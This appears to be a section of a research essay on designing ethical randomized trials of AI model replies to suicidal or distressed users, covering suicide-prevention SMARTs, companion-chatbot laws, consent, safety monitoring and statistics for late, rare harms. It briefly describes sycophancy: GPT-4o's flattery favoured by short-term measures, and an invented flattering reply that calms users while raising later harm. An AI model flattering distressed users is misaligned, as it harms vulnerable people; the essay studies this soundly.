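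A trial can't show how to handle crises or any other moments that it excludes from randomization. Developers can test replies to such moments with simulated users, but they will have the least evidence from real people about the situations where a bad reply can do the most damage.

Software must also detect the conversations that the trial is supposed to exclude. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 otherwise eligible conversations involve imminent danger. A classifier with 95% sensitivity and 90% specificity would exclude 95 of them, along with 990 harmless conversations, and leave 5 people in danger in the trial. A more cautious setting, with 99% sensitivity and 70% specificity, would leave only 1 but exclude 2,970 harmless conversations. The cautious setting is probably worth using, although the results would then apply to fewer people. Since no setting catches everyone, each reply option must also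 be acceptable for someone in danger whom the classifier missed. Showing crisis contacts in every group would help.

### How two trials re-randomized people at risk of suicide

Researchers have already run SMARTs with suicidal participants. *The Comprehensive Adaptive Multisite Prevention of University Student Suicide Trial* (Blalock, Pistorello and colleagues, 2025) describes CAMPUS, a trial at the counseling centers of four American universities. It enrolled students aged 18 to 25 who came for help with moderate to severe suicidal thoughts.

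Half the students began with four to six weekly sessions of Collaborative Assessment and Management of Suicidality (CAMS), in which counselor and student work on the problems the student says are behind the suicidal thoughts. The other half had an improved version of the center's usual counseling, with required weekly sessions and tracking of suicidal thoughts by counselors. From the fourth session on, the counselor rated how the student's suicide risk had changed since the start, from 1 (responder) to 4 (significant worsening). Students rated 1 stopped the trial treatment, but they received monthly emails with crisis resources and could still use the counseling center. Students still rated 2 or higher after the sixth session were considered insufficient responders. A computer randomized them again to up to eight more sessions of either CAMS or a short form of dialectical behavior therapy,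 which teaches skills for coping with distress and strong emotions.

The student's own counselor made the rating and knew which treatment the student was receiving. A counselor who believed in CAMS might have noticed improvement sooner. Interviewers measured the outcomes without knowing which treatment each student had received, so the comparison of strategies remains fair. But counselors' expectations may have influenced who got a second treatment. An assistant that judged whether its own replies had calmed the user would create a similar problem.

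Counselors and interviewers checked for harmful events at every visit, and the interviewers followed a suicide-risk protocol each time. For remote sessions, staff recorded where the student was and whom to call in an emergency. Counselors could schedule extra sessions, and the team could remove a student who got much worse and refer them to more intensive care. Each student kept the same counselor through both stages, because the team feared that a change might worsen suicidal thoughts or lead the student to quit. In trials of assistants, handing a user over to a stranger is also an intervention with risks.

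According to CenterWatch's copy of its registry entry, *Comprehensive Adaptive Multisite Prevention of University Student Suicide*, CAMPUS excluded students whom an intake counselor considered unsuitable for the center because of imminent risk. The trial planned to enroll 480 students, but the entry lists 227. With 480 students, it would have had an 85% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations between the two first treatments. With 227, the same calculation gives a chance of about 50%. If half of the 227 responded to the first treatment and a fifth of the rest dropped out, as the planners assumed, the comparison of second treatments would have about 45 students per group instead of 96. Data collection ended in November 2024, and Blalock and colleagues expected full results in 2025. As of December 2026, the team does not appear to have published them.

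Under a 2002 resolution of the White Mountain Apache Tribe in Arizona, a suicide prevention program receives reports of suicidal behavior and visits the people concerned. O'Keefe, Haroz and colleagues (2019), in *Employing a sequential multiple assignment randomized trial (SMART) to evaluate the impact*, planned a trial with the tribe that would enroll 304 young people through this program. The first randomization would assign them to case management alone or with New Hope, a session of two to four hours on safety planning and coping skills. Sixty days later, a second randomization would assign all of them, however they were doing, to case management alone or with a session in which Elders taught Apache traditions and values.

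The trial therefore needed no definition of insufficient response. It compares four fixed combinations rather than strategies that adapt to each person's response, although the planned analyses also look for differences by age and type of suicidal behavior. Case management means monthly visits from a trained community worker who connects the young person to services. Between 2007 and 2012, while the tribe was using case management alongside other measures, suicide deaths in the community were 38.3% lower than in the previous six years. That before-and-after comparison is weak evidence of cause, but it would have made withholding case management hard to defend. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that, because everyone receives it, the groups may differ less and the trial can't estimate the effect of case management itself.

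At every visit, participants filled in a questionnaire about suicidal thoughts. Those who scored above a cutoff answered six more questions about the past few days. If any answer showed frequent suicidal thoughts, staff called the local behavioral health manager, who could arrange an urgent appointment or a visit to an emergency department. A senior researcher reviewed the plan. The trial excluded anyone whose suicidal thoughts needed immediate intervention.

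*Protocol for the economic evaluation of paraprofessional-led case management* (Kemp, Goklish and colleagues, 2024) reports that the team later raised the upper age limit from 24 to 29. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's copy of the registry entry, *Southwest Hub for American Indian Youth Suicide Prevention Research*, lists the trial as completed with 304 participants. It too appears to have no published outcome results.

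These trials show that universities, tribal authorities and ethics committees will accept re-randomization of people with serious suicidal thoughts. But each trial randomized participants only twice, weeks apart, and a trained person saw them in between. A micro-randomized trial could randomize someone again within a minute, before any human had read the conversation. Such trials with suicidal participants appear to be rarer, and CAMPUS's approval is not a precedent for one. A cautious version might give everybody the same support and randomize whether they also receive a small addition, such as a breathing exercise.

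A trial can give everyone a high standard of care and still find a difference. *Stratified Stepped-Care for Reducing Suicide Attempts and Self-Harm in Youth* reports a trial that randomized 301 people aged 12 to 24 only once. One group received a suicide-prevention program at a good existing standard, and the other received the same program plus treatment matched to each person's assessed risk. The added treatment did not reduce suicide attempts, the main outcome, but the group that received it had less than half the other group's rate of self-harm over 12 months (relative risk 0.46, 95% confidence interval 0.26 to 0.79).

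### Options that the law removes

Laws in two American states already rule out some comparisons for companion chatbots, which simulate a relationship with the user. New York's law took effect in November 2025 and California's in January 2026 (Davis Polk, *California and New York launch AI companion safety laws*).

*N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701* requires operators of AI companions to have a protocol that makes reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts or self-harm and, when it does, refers the user to a crisis service such as the 988 hotline. *California SB 243 (Companion Chatbots 2025)* requires a protocol that prevents the chatbot from producing suicide or self-harm content and refers users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. It also requires operators to publish details of the protocol.

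A trial of a companion chatbot in these states therefore can't have a group that gets no referral after expressing suicidal thoughts. Randomly delaying the referral by a turn or two, so that the chatbot can ask a question first, would also be legally risky. The trial could still randomize the wording of the referral and the text around it. It could also randomize replies before the user expresses any suicidal thoughts, and those replies make up most of the student's conversation.

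California may also restrict direct questions about suicide. The California Legislature's text of the bill requires operators to report on their protocols each year from July 1, 2027. According to an analysis for the Legislature, these reports must include protocols to "prohibit a companion chatbot response about suicidal ideation or actions with the user". If this covers only encouragement and instructions, the chatbot could still ask a question such as "Are you thinking about killing yourself?" On a broader reading, it could refer the user to help but not ask. A developer would need legal advice before including that question among the randomized replies.

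A separate California law, AB 489, prohibits developers from implying that a licensed health professional is producing the AI's replies (Epstein Becker Green, *Novel AI laws target companion AI and mental health*). This rules out any reply option in which the assistant presents itself as a therapist.

A trial that got this wrong could face serious penalties. Mitrani's *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect* reports penalties of up to $15,000 per day in New York. Only the attorney general can enforce New York's law, whereas people can sue under California's, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*.

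The laws are less clear about which general assistants they cover. The analysis of the California bill contrasts companion products such as Replika with general-use models such as ChatGPT. According to WSGR Data Advisor, New York's definition excludes systems that businesses use only for customer service or employee productivity, and those used mainly for research or technical assistance. But an assistant that remembers past conversations and talks with someone every night about their loneliness may come close to meeting the definition of a companion. Whatever the assistant's legal status, a trial with distressed users would do well to treat the referral as part of the standard of care.

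### Consent without spoiling the test

If users know that a trial is comparing questions with validation, they may start noticing the assistant's questions and answer them differently. Researchers could still explain before anyone enrolls that chance will determine some of the assistant's replies, that clinicians consider all of the possible replies acceptable, and that emergency information will always be available. They could also describe the follow-up questions and say who will read the conversations. Afterwards, they could tell participants exactly what they compared. CAMPUS worked even though students and counselors knew which treatment they were using, because the people who measured the outcomes did not know.

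Participants should also understand that the software did not pick the reply to suit them. *Outcome-adaptive randomization in clinical trials* (Sim, 2019) discusses the "therapeutic misconception", in which patients attribute a random assignment to a doctor's judgment about their case. Users of an assistant could easily make the same mistake, since its replies refer to what they have just written.

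Heynemann and colleagues also want researchers to disclose what people give up by taking part. If a trial offers half its users a conversation with a counselor, the researchers should tell the other half how to reach one. Some of them will do so, which will reduce the measured benefit of the offer, but that is better than getting a clear result by keeping people away from help.

Accepting a product's terms of service is a much weaker form of consent than the written consent students gave in CAMPUS. Those students also agreed to the recording of their sessions and could keep their data out of a national archive. A company may mention in its terms that it tests changes, and in the United States the federal rules on human research mostly don't apply to privately funded product tests. Terms of service might be enough for comparing two layouts of a help page, but they are a poor basis for tracking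 someone's suicidal thoughts over several weeks.

Asking for consent in the middle of a crisis would be impractical and unfair, so researchers should ask earlier, when the user is calm. Suicidal thoughts alone do not make someone unable to consent, as CAMPUS shows, but the Apache trial excluded anyone with a condition that prevented fully informed consent. Kimmelman calls for fresh consent whenever the question changes, but researchers can't ask for it at every turn. They could instead describe all possible stages at the start, let people leave at any time without losing access to the assistant, and stop randomizing once a crisis begins.

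Advance consent requires a very large pool of users. If 0.2% of conversations involve escalating risk, as in the earlier example, researchers need 100,000 conversations from consenting users to find 200 such cases. If 5% of users agree and they chat about as much as others, researchers would have to ask users who together account for two million conversations. People who agree may also be calmer or more trusting than those who refuse.

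Minors need additional protection. The Apache trial required a parent's or guardian's consent and the child's own agreement for participants under 18. A user's age is often unknown, and asking a parent for consent could reveal distress that a teenager has hidden at home, perhaps for good reason. It is safer to limit a first trial to adults whose age the researchers have confirmed, although the results would be weak evidence about teenagers.

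### People who never agreed to take part

A reply to one person can also harm another. If a user writes angrily about an ex-partner, warm validation might calm him or reinforce his anger. The ex-partner hasn't consented to the trial and doesn't know it exists. Experts who judge whether two replies are in equipoise should therefore consider everyone the conversation may affect.

The Apache trial excluded people with acute homicidal as well as suicidal thoughts, and a trial of an assistant could likewise exclude cases involving threats to others. It would also need to monitor for harm to others. CAMPUS recorded deaths, suicide attempts, hospital admissions and emergency visits as serious events, all of which happen to the participant. A list for assistants should add violence toward others, threats, and neglect of children in the user's care. Most of these events would be hard to observe, because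 participants may not report them and researchers usually cannot contact the other people involved.

### Monitoring and stopping

Large medical trials often have a data and safety monitoring board, a group of outside experts that reviews results while the trial is running. CAMPUS had a board from the National Institute of Mental Health that met three times a year. The Apache trial's three-member board met twice a year, and researchers had to report a participant's death to it immediately. Many trials have had no such board. Baas and colleagues cite a review of 1,772 randomized trials published in leading journals before 2005, of which only 576 had a monitoring committee or analyzed data before the trial ended.

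A trial run on an AI assistant can enroll people much faster than one run in a clinic. At 1,000 users a day, about 120,000 people would join between meetings of a monitoring board that met every four months. The trial should therefore schedule reviews by the number of users enrolled, start with small groups, and pause before each increase.

Deciding when to stop a trial is difficult because some serious events, such as suicide attempts, will happen under any option. Blalock and colleagues cite a survey in which 2.4% of university students reported a suicide attempt in the past year. At that rate, 10,000 ordinary students would make about 18 attempts in four weeks even with no trial running, and distressed users would probably make more. Stopping at the first attempt would therefore end almost any trial of useful size. But waiting for statistical proof would take too long. If one option led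 to 1 serious event per 1,000 users and another to 2, the trial would need about 23,500 users per option for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

A board therefore needs to review individual cases as well as totals. Clinicians could read every conversation that preceded a serious event and suspend an option if a reply seemed to have contributed. The board would also compare groups, using stricter statistical limits because repeated checks raise the chance of a false alarm. Testing at the usual 5% level at five evenly spaced points gives about a 14% chance of one. The limits can reasonably be looser for harm than for benefit, because suspending a good reply by mistake usually does less harm than continuing with a dangerous one.

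Baas and colleagues distinguish the board's response to unforeseen safety problems from its oversight of changes that the protocol already specifies. The board should not change the trial whenever a trend looks interesting, because departing from the protocol's plans without a safety reason can make the results impossible to interpret. The software should be able to switch off one option within minutes and return everyone to a default that clinicians have approved.

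### Shifting users toward the better option

Some trials use response-adaptive randomization, which gradually shifts the allocation so that more participants receive the option that is doing better so far. One version works like an urn that starts with a ball for each option. A ball drawn at random determines the next participant's option. Each success adds a ball for the option that produced it, and each failure adds a ball for the other option.

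Robertson, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials*, describe an early use of this rule that went badly. A trial of a machine that supplies oxygen to the blood of critically ill newborns enrolled 12 babies. Eleven received the new treatment and survived, and the only baby who received the conventional treatment died. Few people found a comparison with one baby convincing, and researchers ran another trial with fixed probabilities. The method has since improved, and machine-learning companies widely use versions of it. Robertson and colleagues therefore argue for judging each version by the goals of the trial.

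The ethical case for adaptive allocation is weaker than it looks. Sim points out that if early results are strong enough to justify changing the odds of assignment, they seem strong enough to justify giving the next person the better option with certainty. If they aren't, concern for the participant doesn't require changing the odds at all. The philosopher Alex London, who coauthored the *Rejoinder*, instead defends the method on the grounds that the changing probabilities imitate a health system in which more and more experts come to favor one treatment as the data arrive. This makes adaptive allocation permissible without making fixed allocation wrong.

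An adaptive trial may also need more participants, so more people can receive the worse reply. Suppose a fixed trial needs 400 users and gives the worse reply to 200 of them. An adaptive trial that gives it to only 30% of users but needs 700 would give it to 210. Early participants benefit little from adaptation because there are no results yet to guide it. Some late participants still receive a reply after strong evidence that it is worse.

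An assistant trial can also adjust its randomization probabilities within seconds of a user's next message, but data on wellbeing four weeks later may arrive only after enrollment has finished. Adjusting the probabilities based on calmer messages or thumbs-up ratings could send more and more users toward flattery, much as OpenAI's short-term measures favored the sycophantic GPT-4o. Fixed probabilities with strict safety limits are therefore better for a first trial. Researchers could then drop or replace an option between waves, once they have the four-week results.

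### Is a trial worse than an untested release?

Developers already give millions of people replies that nobody has compared in a trial. If experts cannot tell which of two acceptable policies is better, releasing one of them to everybody is also a gamble, and the developer learns less from it than from a trial. Suppose that 2% of distressed users are seriously worse off a month later under one policy and 3% under the other, but nobody knows which policy has the lower rate. Releasing one chosen by guesswork to a million such users would harm an average of 25,000. A trial with 10,000 users would expose its participants to the same average risk, 2.5%, and would almost always identify the better policy. Releasing that policy to the next million would then harm about 20,000 instead of 25,000.

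The argument works only if both policies are acceptable and the trial measures the harm that matters. It also applies more directly to a trial that assigns each user to a complete policy than to one that randomizes every turn. Randomizing every turn can produce sequences of replies that nobody would release as a product, so participants may bear risks that an untested release would not have imposed. A developer that releases one policy has at least decided that it is best for its users. In a trial, someone who wrote to an assistant in despair may feel used if they later learn that the reply was chosen at random, even if it was a good one.

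Experiments suggest that many people share this unease. Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019) reported 16 studies with 5,873 participants in *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*. In one scenario, a hospital director who wants doctors to follow safety precautions prints them on the doctors' badges, hangs them up as posters, or randomly assigns patients to doctors with one or the other to see which works better. People often rated the experiment as less appropriate than imposing either policy on everyone. The effect persisted when there was no reason to prefer one policy to the other, and it was as strong among people with more education.

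Mislavsky, Dietvorst and Simonsohn (2020) came to a different conclusion in *Critical Condition*. In six studies of corporate experiments, people objected to an experiment no more than to its worst policy. If they found all of the policies acceptable, they accepted the experiment too, even when it involved deception or lacked consent. The two sets of results may conflict less than they seem to. If people rate one policy 4 out of 5, another 2, and an experiment with both 2.5, they show aversion to the experiment when it is compared with the average of its policies, but not when it is compared with the worse one.

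These studies asked people to judge short descriptions, and a suicidal person talking to an assistant is a much more sensitive case than a hospital poster. People's dislike of an experiment also doesn't show that it harms anyone. But Heynemann and colleagues point out that research depends on the trust of participants and the public. A company that secretly randomized replies to distressed people could make it harder for anyone to run a careful trial later. Before starting, researchers could show the exact replies to people who have been suicidal and ask whether they would have accepted being given one at random.

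## Estimating harms that appear weeks later

Suppose a user harms himself five weeks after a conversation in which the assistant wrote twenty replies. Any of those replies may have contributed, or the cause may have been unrelated to the assistant, such as a lost job or a quarrel. Few other users will have harmed themselves, so researchers will have few cases to compare. The users whom the assistant hurt most may also have deleted the app, in which case researchers may never learn what happened to them.

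A trial can estimate whether a certain reply makes harm weeks later more common, though it can't determine what caused a single case. This requires estimating a different effect from the one micro-randomized trials usually report, enrolling many more people, and having a way to reach users who have left.

### The distal causal excursion effect

The causal excursion effect compares two options at one decision point by what happens soon afterwards. The statistician Tianchen Qian (2025), in *Distal Causal Excursion Effects*, extends the idea to an outcome $Y$ that researchers measure once, at the end of the study. Let $D$ be the trial's own policy, meaning its rule for drawing options at random. $D_t^1$ is the same policy except that everyone eligible at point $t$ gets option 1, and $D_t^0$ is the same except that everyone gets option 0 there. The *distal causal excursion effect* is

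$$
\tau_t(s) = E\big[\,Y(D_t^1) - Y(D_t^0) \;\big|\; S_t = s\,\big],
$$

where $S_t$ is again whatever part of the history the researchers want to examine. All draws before and after point $t$ stay random, so the effect averages over them.

The trial's data identify the effect through weights, as in a SMART:

$$
\tau_t(s) = E[\,W_t\,Y \mid S_t = s\,], \qquad
W_t = \begin{cases}
1/p_t & \text{if eligible and given option 1}\\
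-1/(1-p_t) & \text{if eligible and given option 0}\\
0 & \text{if ineligible.}
\end{cases}
$$

Here $p_t$ is the probability, given the history, that the trial gives an eligible person option 1. Ineligible people have a weight of zero because they get option 0 under both altered policies.

In an invented example, 10,000 users start a conversation, and 6,000 of them are eligible at the third reply. A fair draw gives 3,000 a question (option 1) and 3,000 validation (option 0). A month later, 24 of the first group and 18 of the second are seriously worse off. The formula gives

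$$
\frac{2 \times 24 - 2 \times 18}{10{,}000} = 0.12\%.
$$

The difference is 0.2 percentage points among eligible users, but only 60% of users were eligible. The distal effect is therefore the effect across everyone who started, whereas the proximal effect applies only to eligible moments.

Qian points out a more important difference. The proximal effect covers the history only up to the next outcome or a few points beyond it, so it ignores how today's option changes later opportunities to help. The distal effect includes this, because $Y$ comes after all the later decision points. Qian's fourth example has two of them. Option 1 at the first point improves the outcome by $\beta_1$, and option 1 at the second improves it by $\beta_2$. But choosing option 1 at the first point lowers the chance of being eligible at the second by $\rho_1$. If the trial gives eligible people option 1 with probability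 $p$, then

$$
\tau_1 = \beta_1 - \beta_2\, p\, \rho_1 .
$$

Suppose that an assistant's first reply either suggests a counselor or validates, and that the suggestion itself raises wellbeing a month later by 1 point. At the second decision point, half of the users still in the conversation receive help with a safety plan, which is also worth 1 point. After validation 90% of users stay, but after the suggestion only 50% do. The suggestion therefore brings 1 point directly and $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$ points on average from the safety plan, a total of 1.25. Validation brings $0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.45$. The difference is 0.8, as the formula gives:

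$$
\tau_1 = 1 - 1 \times 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.8 .
$$

The suggestion still does more good than harm here. If the safety plan were worth 6 points, the effect would be $1 - 6 \times 0.5 \times 0.4 = -0.2$, so a reply that helps everyone who reads it would do net harm by driving people away.

### Early prompts in HeartSteps

Qian applied the method to HeartSteps, the walking app whose suggestions raised step counts over the next half hour, mostly in the first weeks. Qian examined whether suggestions during the first five weeks raised the 37 participants' average daily steps in the sixth.

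Averaged over the five weeks, one extra suggestion raised daily steps in the sixth week by an estimated 69 (95% confidence interval −107 to 245). When Qian let the effect change linearly over time, it started at 344 steps for the first suggestion (−74 to 761) and changed by −3.4 steps with each later decision point (−7.5 to 0.7). With a more flexible curve, the estimated effect rose through the first week, then fell to zero over about the next week. The earliest suggestions appear to have had the largest lasting effect, although they came longest before the outcome was measured. Qian suggests that they helped people form a habit, and that later suggestions reached people who already had one or had stopped paying attention.

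This pattern is plausible but far from established, since the intervals for the average and for the straight line all include zero. The estimates are imprecise because each participant supplied up to 210 proximal outcomes but only one distal outcome, so the analysis compares just 37 distal outcomes. In Qian's simulations, the method gave nearly unbiased estimates and accurate confidence intervals with as few as 30 people, even when the model for predicting the outcome was wrong, but accurate intervals can still be too wide to be useful.

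In *Dynamic Causal Mediation Analysis for Intensive Longitudinal Data* (2025), Qian split the long-term effect of a suggestion into two parts, one through the steps people took in the next half hour and one through every other route. On average, the first part was 25 steps (−3 to 53) and the second was 32 (−110 to 174). At the start of the study, the first part was 73 steps (26 to 120), an interval that excludes zero. The flexible curve for the second part peaked at about 400 steps around the fifth day, with much more uncertainty. If that peak is real, a developer who judged early suggestions by the next half hour would miss most of their value.

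The same analysis could estimate how much of a reply's effect on someone's next month comes from changing their next message. But it requires an assumption that randomization doesn't guarantee. The computer randomized only the suggestions, so something unrecorded, such as feeling energetic that week, could affect how much people walked both right away and later. Qian also leaves yes-or-no outcomes and missing data to future work, and a trial measuring self-harm would have both. The University of Michigan added a way to estimate the distal effect to its MRTAnalysis software in September 2025, and describes splitting the effect into two parts as experimental.

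### The same reply under a different policy

HeartSteps kept sending random suggestions during the sixth week. Qian notes that the earlier suggestions might have had a different effect if the app had stopped sending them that week. Both the proximal and distal effects depend on the trial's schedule, but the distal effect depends on later random assignments as well as earlier ones.

Another of Qian's examples shows how much the estimated effect of a question can depend on how often the trial asks questions. Suppose each question an assistant asks improves the outcome by $\beta$, but each pair of questions in a row lowers it by $\alpha$. If the trial asks at each point with probability $p$, the effect of one question in the middle of the conversation is $\beta - 2\alpha p$. With $\beta = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.6$, the effect is 0.76 in a trial that asks 20% of the time and 0.04 in a trial that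 asks 80% of the time. In a product that always asks, the effect is −0.2, so the question does harm. Each number is correct for its own policy, and a developer should use the one whose policy is most like the planned product's.

Researchers can instead use the trial's data to estimate the late outcome under a complete new policy. This requires multiplying the weights from all the decision points, and the product soon becomes unstable. Suppose the assistant in a trial asks a question with probability 50% at each of 20 points, and the developer wants to know about a policy of asking with probability 70%. Each decision then has a weight of 1.4 if the assistant asked and 0.6 if it didn't. Multiplied over 20 decisions, the weights become so unequal that 10,000 users provide about as much information as 510 equally weighted ones.

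Wolf, Mitra and Ertefaie (2026), in *Nonparametric Estimation of Optimal Stochastic Just-In-Time Adaptive Interventions for Distal Outcomes*, propose *tilting* the new policy toward the trial's own policy at early decision points:

$$
q_t^{\alpha} = (t/T)^{\alpha}\, q_t + \{1 - (t/T)^{\alpha}\}\, p_t .
$$

Here $q_t$ is the new policy's probability for an option, $p_t$ is the trial's, $T$ is the number of decision points, and $\alpha$ now sets the amount of tilting, with $\alpha = 0$ meaning none. With $\alpha = 1$, the 10,000 users in the example have an effective sample size of about 3,300. But the estimate now describes a slightly different policy, which behaves like the trial at first and like the product only toward the end. That would be an awkward compromise for HeartSteps, where the early prompts may have mattered most. Wolf and colleagues use the data to choose the amount of tilting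 that balances the two errors.

### How many people a rare harm requires

Suppose that 0.10% of users come to serious harm within a month under one strategy and 0.15% under another. For a two-arm trial with a 5% error rate and 80% power, the number of people needed in each arm is

$$
n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2\; \frac{p_0(1-p_0) + p_1(1-p_1)}{(p_1 - p_0)^2} \approx 78{,}000 .
$$

The expected number of harmed users would be 78 in one arm and 117 in the other. With 10,000 people per arm, the expected numbers would be 10 and 15, and the trial would have about a 17% chance of detecting the difference. Yet a 50% increase in serious harm is a large effect, and in a product with ten million such users it would mean 5,000 more people harmed each month.

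Randomizing every reply requires many more people. Suppose the second strategy differs from the first in ten replies, each of which adds a tenth of the extra harm. A trial that assigns each person either all ten riskier replies or none requires about 157,000 people. If the trial instead randomizes each of the ten replies with probability ½, about nine in ten users receive between three and seven of the riskier ones. Because users then differ much less in their exposure, detecting the average effect of one reply requires about 1.6 million people. For rare harms, it is therefore usually better to compare whole strategies first. Randomizing single replies can then help show which ones matter, using more common outcomes such as distress.

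Smaller trials often observe no serious events at all. That is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. If the true risk is $p$, the chance of seeing no events among $n$ people is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$
p \approx \frac{3}{n},
$$

which is the upper end of the 95% confidence interval. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends this "rule of three" for samples of more than 30. With no events among 3,000 users, the risk could still be 1 in 1,000. If only 150 of those users had conversations that escalated, the risk for people like them could be as high as 2%.

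According to the guide, reviewers should also ask how thoroughly and for how long researchers looked for harm. If a large trial records no harmful events, some may have been missed. For example, about 18 suicide attempts would be expected among 10,000 students in four weeks, so a trial of that size and length that recorded none would almost certainly have missed some.

### Using an early outcome in place of a late one

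Because late harms are slow and rare, researchers often measure a *surrogate*, an earlier outcome that stands in for the later one. Cancer researchers, for example, use the size of a tumor in place of survival. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several surrogates into one prediction. They start with old data that contain the surrogates $S$, background characteristics $X$ and the late outcome $Y$, and estimate

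$$
\mu(s, x) = E[\,Y \mid S = s,\, X = x\,].
$$

This is the *surrogate index*. In a new trial, researchers calculate the index for each participant and compare its average between the two groups. If the relationships are linear, this is the same as multiplying the effect on each surrogate by how strongly that surrogate predicts the late outcome, then adding the results.

The comparison gives the right answer under three assumptions. The trial must have assigned people fairly, which randomization ensures. Surrogates must predict the late outcome in the same way in the old data as in the trial (*comparability*). And once we know someone's surrogates and background, knowing which option they received must tell us nothing more about the late outcome (*surrogacy*):

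$$
A \perp Y \mid S, X .
$$

Nobody can check surrogacy when the trial lacks the late outcome and the old data lack the treatment. Athey and colleagues tested the method on data that included both, from a Californian job-training program. They set aside the long-term results at one site and predicted them using the other three. Estimates based on employment, earnings and benefit records from the first year and a half came close to the program's effect over nine years, with standard errors 35% smaller. This is encouraging, but early employment is much more similar to later employment than a calm message is to the absence of self-harm a month later.

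In this invented example, an assistant gives either its ordinary reply or a flattering one. Old data come from the ordinary reply.

| Reply | Share whose next message is calm | Later harm among calm users | Later harm among the rest | Later harm overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 50% | 2% | 6% | 4.0% |
| Flattering | 70% | 5% | 6% | 5.3% |

The surrogate index applies the old rates to the flattering reply and predicts a harm rate of $0.7 \times 2\% + 0.3 \times 6\% = 3.2\%$, which would be a reduction, but harm actually increases to 5.3%. The flattering reply calms people partly by agreeing that they need no help, so calm no longer predicts harm as it did in the old data.

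Statisticians call this reversal the *surrogate paradox*. *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) lists three conditions that together rule it out. Here, the conditions are that calmer users do better, that the new reply leaves users at least as calm, and that equally calm users do no worse after the new reply than after the old one. The first two hold in the table, and a developer could easily check them and feel reassured. The third fails, because 5% of calm users come to harm after the new reply, compared with 2% after the old one. But to show this, a developer would need the late outcomes that the surrogate was meant to replace.

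The reply could also do harm solely by making people calmer. Being calmer may help most people but hurt those whose distress would have made them phone a friend, and the reply may calm mainly the second group. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) defines the paradox to include such cases, in which a treatment improves the surrogate and the surrogate improves the outcome on average, but the treatment worsens the outcome. If calm users in the old data did better because of something the data didn't record, such as a supportive family, calming somebody without one may achieve little. Even if the reply makes nobody less calm and calmness hurts nobody, the reply can harm some people while improving the average outcome, as *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* (2017) shows.

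*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts, mostly from online platforms, who largely agreed that short-term and long-term results rarely point in opposite directions. In 200 A/B tests at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. But these comparisons mostly concern the same business measure at two dates, such as how much people use a service, rather than early satisfaction and later injury. Companies also tend to stop experiments that look bad early, so they have less evidence about how harmful changes develop.

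The exceptions, where long-term effects reverse short-term ones, are more relevant to assistants. Facebook removed some of its penalties for low-quality content, such as clickbait, for a random group of users, who were more active after a month but less active after two years. Reducing notifications led users to spend less time at first but more after a year. Participants at the workshop named content quality as one of the areas where reversals are more common. Sycophancy looks similar, because flattery is easy to enjoy at first and its harms come later.

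A surrogate can also stop working because a company starts to pursue it. One participant described a company that finds that people who are active after 7 days tend to stay, and then sends everybody a notification every 7 days. The notifications raise the early measure without creating the interest it used to reflect. Training an assistant to make next messages calmer could likewise improve that measure without improving the later outcome it is meant to predict.

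Surrogates are safer as a supplement to late outcomes than as a replacement for them. *On the role of surrogates in the efficient estimation of treatment effects* (Kallus and Mao, 2020) shows how to use them this way without assuming surrogacy. Researchers could follow up a random tenth of the users in each group, learn separately for each reply how early measures relate to later harm, and apply those relationships to everyone. In the example, the follow-up would reveal the 5% among calm users, and the estimate would settle near 5.3%. The better the early measures predict the late outcome, the fewer people researchers need to follow up. In the table, calmness accounts for about 1% or less of the variation in harm, so using it would hardly reduce that number.

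### When harmed users do not answer

Following up with users only helps if they answer, and some may not answer because they were harmed. Suppose a trial assigns 1,000 users to receive validation and 1,000 to receive a question, then sends them all a survey in the app a month later. Suppose also that the question is more harmful, and that many of the users it hurt have deleted the app by then, so they never see the survey.

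| First reply | Users harmed | Harmed users who answer | Unharmed users who answer | Harm rate in the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | 40 of 1,000 | 30 | 768 | 3.8% |
| Question | 60 of 1,000 | 18 | 752 | 2.3% |

The survey makes the question look safer, although it harmed 50% more people. The two groups have nearly the same response rate (80% and 77%), so comparing the rates would raise little suspicion.

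Statistical corrections can adjust only for what the researchers recorded, as with the psychotherapy students' missing ratings, and here the unrecorded harm itself affects who answers. Researchers can put bounds on the harm rate by assuming first that none of the missing users were harmed and then that all of them were. In this case, the rate could be anywhere from 1.8% to 24.8% after the question and from 3.0% to 23.2% after validation. When a harm is rare, even 20% missing answers make these bounds too wide to be useful.

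A large trial shows that dropout can be related to risk in practice. *Population-based outreach versus care as usual to prevent suicide attempt* (Simon, Beck and colleagues, 2016) describes its plan. Each week, software searched health records for adult outpatients who had reported frequent thoughts of death or self-harm on a routine questionnaire. It randomly assigned them to usual care, an offer of care management by online message, or an offer of an online course in coping skills with messages from a coach. The trial randomized 18,882 patients (Simon, Shortreed and colleagues, *Effect of offering care management or online dialectical behavior therapy skills training*).

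Offering care management did not reduce self-harm, and offering the skills course significantly increased it, according to the NIH Pragmatic Trials Collaboratory's *SPOT Finds No Reduction in Suicide Risk for At-Risk Adults* (2022). The increase is less certain under a broader definition of self-harm, by which the rate in the skills group was 17% higher but could have been anywhere from 3% lower to 41% higher. The skills course was a supportive online program based on an established therapy, yet it failed to help and may have done harm, so we can't assume that a kindly worded reply is harmless.

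Patients who started one of the programs but stopped within three months had the highest risk, above those who stayed longer and those who never responded to the invitation (NIH Pragmatic Trials Collaboratory's *UH3 Project*). They may have stopped because they were getting worse, so this doesn't show that stopping caused harm. But a survey of patients still active at three months would have missed the group at greatest risk.

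### Outcomes from health and death records

The trial avoided this problem because it didn't depend on patients' answers. Simon and colleagues planned to find suicide attempts over 18 months through clinic records, insurance claims and death certificates. They planned to compare everyone by the group the computer had assigned, whether or not they took part in a program. They enrolled only members of the health systems' insurance plans, so that claims would also show treatment elsewhere. Patients who left the plan couldn't be followed after that, and the researchers planned extra weighted analyses to check whether these losses affected the results.

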